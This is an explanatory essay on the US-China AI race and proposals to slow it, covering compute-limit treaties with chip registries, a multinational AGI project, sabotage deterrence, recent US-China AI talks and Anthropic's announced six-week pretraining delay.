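The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said their companies want general AI, but several prominent Chinese scientists believe it will need a body and experience of the physical world, which larger language models would not provide. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Zhipu now wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". The post describes Chinese labs as believing in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

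In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatens human survival. According to the same post, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, but it shows that at least some people close to the leadership take superintelligence seriously. That could make them more cautious or more eager to build it first.

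Public statements can't settle whether China is losing a race or not racing, because its government would have as much reason to sound conciliatory in either case. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, Liang (2026) asked whether the leading powers could keep technological rivalry from becoming permanent confrontation.

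### How companies and officials promoted the race story

The idea of an AI race with China has been very useful to American companies. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. The following year, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators at a hearing after a privacy scandal that restrictions would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

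Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million defense contract in 2022. In January 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War." Opponents of a California safety bill warned in 2024 that the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI's 2025 proposals for national AI policy mentioned China more than 30 times.

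People have used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites it as a reason to keep advanced chips from China, while the chipmaker Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Biden's officials thought the race was to reach AGI first, but some of Trump's thought AGI was a distraction and the winner would be whoever's technology the world relied on. This disagreement over what the race is for makes it doubtful that the race itself is forcing their decisions.

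The US government has not always acted as if it feared defeat, either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed its survival depended on reaching superintelligence first would be unlikely to let its rival buy the equipment.

Much of this evidence comes from a small group of writers. The Transformer article draws on a paper its author wrote with the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on the same paper and on Ó hÉigeartaigh's other work. The evidence that companies exaggerated the race is strong, but the evidence about what Chinese leaders want is much weaker. A danger can also be real even if companies profit from it. Chinese models are now close enough to American ones that businesses around the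 world treat them as a cheaper alternative, so at least the commercial rivalry is real.

If officials have overestimated China's determination to race, the United States could slow down at less risk than they think. Nationalizing the labs might make slowing down easier, because publicly owned labs would have no investors who profit from the belief that China is determined to race. But a government that had taken over the labs in the name of beating China would still need people to hold that belief to justify the takeover. Leaders can feel and act on pressure that their rivals are not yet exerting, as happened in the Soviet war scare of 1927.

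Claims that countries are in a race can also help create one. Samm Sacks, an American researcher on Chinese technology policy, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when Washington published its AI Action Plan in the summer of 2025. The plan began by stating that the United States was in a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant told a meeting in Shanghai that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

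## 2025–2026: Agreements between states and slowing down alone

A government that races because it fears a foreign rival will still have that fear after taking over its own labs. It could slow down more safely if the rival agreed to do the same, joined it in a common project, fell too far behind to matter, or expected to lose whatever it built. Each of these requires knowing a good deal about what happens in other countries' data centers.

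### A treaty on the largest training runs

A treaty could forbid any country to train a model with more than a set number of computing operations. Governments would prefer to limit dangerous abilities directly, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Operations are easier to estimate in advance, because a very large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity.

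In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), posted online in July 2025, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield describes the institutions this would require. Countries would first make their own companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a common threshold at the time. An International AI Agency would then set shared safety standards, check that members kept to them, and spread the benefits of AI. It would be modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants. Finally, under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards.

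These advanced chips are a good point of control because they make up only about 1 in 400,000 chips, and a handful of companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate their production. Belfield thinks a registry of their owners could start with reports from six companies, including the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. Stockpiling would not help a country for long, since new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

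Inspectors could check the registry by asking to see a random sample of chips. Suppose it lists a million chips, and a government has secretly moved 10,000 of them to a hidden data center. A sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, the hidden data center would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁶ operations. Monthly inspections would almost certainly expose it before then.

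Inspectors could also check where a chip is without visiting it, by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip 500 kilometers away can answer in about 5 milliseconds, while one 9,000 kilometers away needs at least 90. The chip's owner can delay the answer but can't make it arrive sooner. (Belfield puts the difference between Europe and China at a few microseconds, which is far too small.)

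These checks catch cheating that needs a lot of equipment. If better methods let developers train the same model with a tenth of the operations, the hidden data center could train it in a month, and the run would also fall under the limit. Belfield accepts that large improvements of this kind would weaken the case for his plan. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit and interview researchers about their work, as the IAEA interviews scientists. The registry would also omit chips from manufacturers that don't report to it, and China is building up its own chip industry.

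Governments and companies may resist inspection too. The IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to agree on a model for its inspections. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty on biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. Belfield suggests that inspectors check only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment.

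Belfield's plan would do little to end the race with China, because he expects China to stay out. He cites general hostility between the two countries, Chinese anger at American chip controls, and American fears of espionage. Even without China, the agency could stop its members from undercutting one another's safety rules, but American officials would still worry about Beijing. Unlike the present controls, though, the plan would let China buy advanced chips again if it accepted inspection.

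Barnett and Scher want an agreement that includes the major powers from the start and goes much further. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. They would then use it to halt frontier work until researchers knew how to proceed safely, which could take decades. A halt that long would be much harder to keep than a five-year missile treaty, because chips and training methods outside the agreement could keep improving.

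### A project with many owners

Governments could also own a single project together. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organization in the world legally allowed to develop advanced AI. Joint ownership would simplify inspection, as it would have for uranium under the Baruch Plan. Any large training run outside the project would be a violation, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would still have to track chips and data centers everywhere.

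The project would also need protection from its own members. An engineer could take the weights or a new training method home. Because copying leaves the original in place, the other members might not notice until another country had an equally good model. Something similar happened to Urenco, a company Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up around 1970 to enrich uranium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in 1975 and used them to start its enrichment program.

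The country that hosted the data centers could also seize them. One safeguard is a chip that runs only with permission from several parties, which Belfield lists as a possible hardware control. If the chips needed every member government's permission, no single member could take over the project, but any of them could stop it.

If the United States and China both joined the project and neither kept a secret one, neither would have a rival in building the most powerful AI. But they would have to trust each other more than under a treaty, because they would be sharing the technology itself, not just information about chips. Their armies and companies would still compete, so each government would have reason to want more than its share of what the project produced.

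### An alliance that outgrows its rivals

Belfield's last proposal is an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies, which could form without their rivals' consent. It would carry out the largest training runs at heavily guarded sites. The partnership would begin with a pilot project, grow, absorb its members' other frontier projects, and seek agreements with adversaries only at the end. Belfield argues for it partly because of cost, as he expected that by 2030 a single frontier run could require 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, too much for almost any company.

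Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. They would have to stop companies from evading chip controls and Chinese developers from training their models on the output of American ones. Members of an alliance would therefore need to watch one another's exports and cloud companies, since a Chinese developer can rent computing power in a third country without smuggling anything. This sort of cheating could stay hidden for a long time, perhaps until a Chinese model turned out better than the alliance expected.

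An alliance ends rivalry among its members, as a merger does between labs, but it also creates a bigger opponent for everyone else, which is why Bukharin thought a united Europe would arm against America and Asia. The strategy assumes that rivals will eventually give up or accept the alliance's terms. The Soviet Union did neither, even though it was four years behind the United States in testing an atomic bomb, so a two-year lead may not be long enough to discourage China.

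### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI's Alexandr Wang argued that governments could restrain each other without an agreement. They expected that if one country came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Rivals could begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb the data centers. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the great powers' position.

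*The Manhattan Trap* treats a possible Chinese attack on American data centers as a reason not to race. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that the threat of such attacks would keep countries from racing. They suggested building data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war.

Governments would have to rely on spies and satellites instead of inspectors. Barnett and Scher point out that the arrangement is stable only if rivals can see each other's projects and reach them. Security would have to stop terrorists from stealing a model while still letting foreign governments watch and interfere. A government that feared theft would find this hard to accept, because a spy who can damage a model may also be able to copy it.

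A country could cheat by moving its computers underground or spreading a training run over many small sites. Satellites would probably reveal a large new data center before it opened, since building one takes many months, but other countries might get no warning of a better training method.

Nuclear deterrence is simpler, because a country threatens to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss. A country that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, and must guess how close the rival is. If it acts too early, it may start a war over a project that was years from success. Sabotage can also make the target more determined. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more people and money into a secret weapons program.

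If the threats worked, neither country could gain by rushing to build superintelligence. Both would still have good reason to collect chips, harden their data centers and improve their spying, in case the other tried. The threats might therefore slow the most dangerous part of the race while making both governments spend more on these preparations.

### Rulers without rivals

Some people think the first country to build superintelligence would have no more rivals. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), they believe the winner could stop every other AI program by threats or war. The pressure to race would then be gone for good. The paper notes that *Superintelligence Strategy* warns this might lead to an "unshakable totalitarian regime" that keeps power through AI surveillance.

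Bukharin had a similar worry about the world trust he imagined, in which one class would rule the other more firmly than ever. Foreign countries limit what rulers can do at home, partly because people can leave. More than two and a half million East Germans moved to the West between 1949 and 1961, when their government built a wall to stop them. But foreign enemies give rulers a reason for secrecy and repression, as they did in Stalin's Soviet Union. If one country defeated all its rivals, its rulers would lose this excuse, but its people would have nowhere else to go.

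An alliance might do better than a single country if its members could restrain one another. That would depend on who held the chips and the model weights. If nearly all of both were in the United States, the other members could object to an American decision but do little to stop it.

Barnett and Scher rate several possible futures by how much of each danger they carry. "Lock-in" means that harmful values or rulers become permanent.

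| Scenario | Loss of control of AI | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| US national project that seeks control of AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |

Even the halt, which they favor, carries a medium risk of lock-in. Any authority that can stop AI development everywhere has great power, so someone has to be able to remove its leaders. An agency that only inspects data centers and recommends withholding chips seems safer in this respect than one that owns the technology, because its member states would keep their independence and their own armies, though this would also allow them to break the agreement.

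### What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China have agreed to far less than any of these plans propose. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials think such talks give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Even if the talks produce no further agreement, each side may learn how hard the other is racing.

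In September the United States and China added the incident channel and a regular dialogue. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release and of keeping humans in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

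Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country has an obvious way to check whether the other is following the new agreement. Governments can count foreign missile silos by satellite, but they can't use satellites to tell whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation or just approved it.

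The rivalry continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted American labs to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. The presidents plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

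Nothing the two governments have announced limits the size of a training run. The incident channel would not slow the race but could make it less dangerous by preventing an accidental war, such as one that starts when a country mistakes an AI system's malfunction for an attack.

A larger group of governments has been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the UN's convention on conventional weapons. The United States and Russia have resisted a binding treaty. Even a strict treaty would leave countries free to compete over the AI models that could run the weapons.

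### One company slows down

A developer can also slow down without an agreement. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause if its models became too dangerous. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's argument that if one developer stopped while others continued, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace". Marx and Engels described competition between factory owners similarly. According to a text from Fudan University, Anthropic would support a pause if leading labs in several countries stopped together and each could verify that the others had stopped.

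On November 30, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had slowed down on its own, delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei would extend it if necessary. The announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic first sold shares to the public, when it had new investors to satisfy.

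Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used a model to estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group considers slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers are still working during the delay and can presumably use some of the idle chips for experiments. The two judgments don't really conflict, since Amodei was describing Anthropic's position in the race and the AI Futures Project was estimating when dangerous AI would arrive.

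The group expects more from a second measure in the essay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei proposed a law requiring all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. The table gives the group's median estimates of the delay if developers kept to each waiting period throughout the coming years of rapid progress.

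| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new AI model, and each model would otherwise help build the next. These estimates come from a forecasting model, and the group describes the effects of the longer waiting period as highly uncertain.

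Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a delay is real. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposts the announcement on an internet forum. One reader there asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another claimed that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn to safety problems, in which case the pause set Anthropic back less relative to OpenAI than it seemed. Governments would have the same difficulty with each other. A satellite can show that a data center is using power, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

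### From a company to a country

Anthropic's delay is some evidence that competition leaves room for choice. Firm B in the shoe example could also have waited six weeks to buy its machines. Waiting would have cost it 12 pence per worker per day but not put it out of business. But we can't infer from the delay whether a government would do the same, because a company that falls behind loses customers, while a government may fear losing a war.

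The delay also set the United States back much less than it did Anthropic. Amodei put the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If OpenAI and Google keep working, Anthropic can stop for six weeks without reducing that lead. A single national project that stopped for six weeks would lose between a ninth and a quarter of it. But a government could make all its labs wait at once, which no company can do.

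Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and partly because he believes that AI will bring great benefits and that developers can build it safely. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip controls. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

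The group would start with a pause in AI research anyway, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. A pause could persuade Chinese leaders because the United States would be giving something up. But those leaders could also use the time to catch up, much as the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program after Nixon ended the American one.

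Gorbachev could cut his army without waiting for the West because nuclear weapons still protected the Soviet Union. If superintelligence could disable nuclear weapons, as the strongest supporters of a race believe, a country that stopped AI development on its own would have no such protection. If superintelligence could not disable them, American leaders could safely wait much longer than six weeks.
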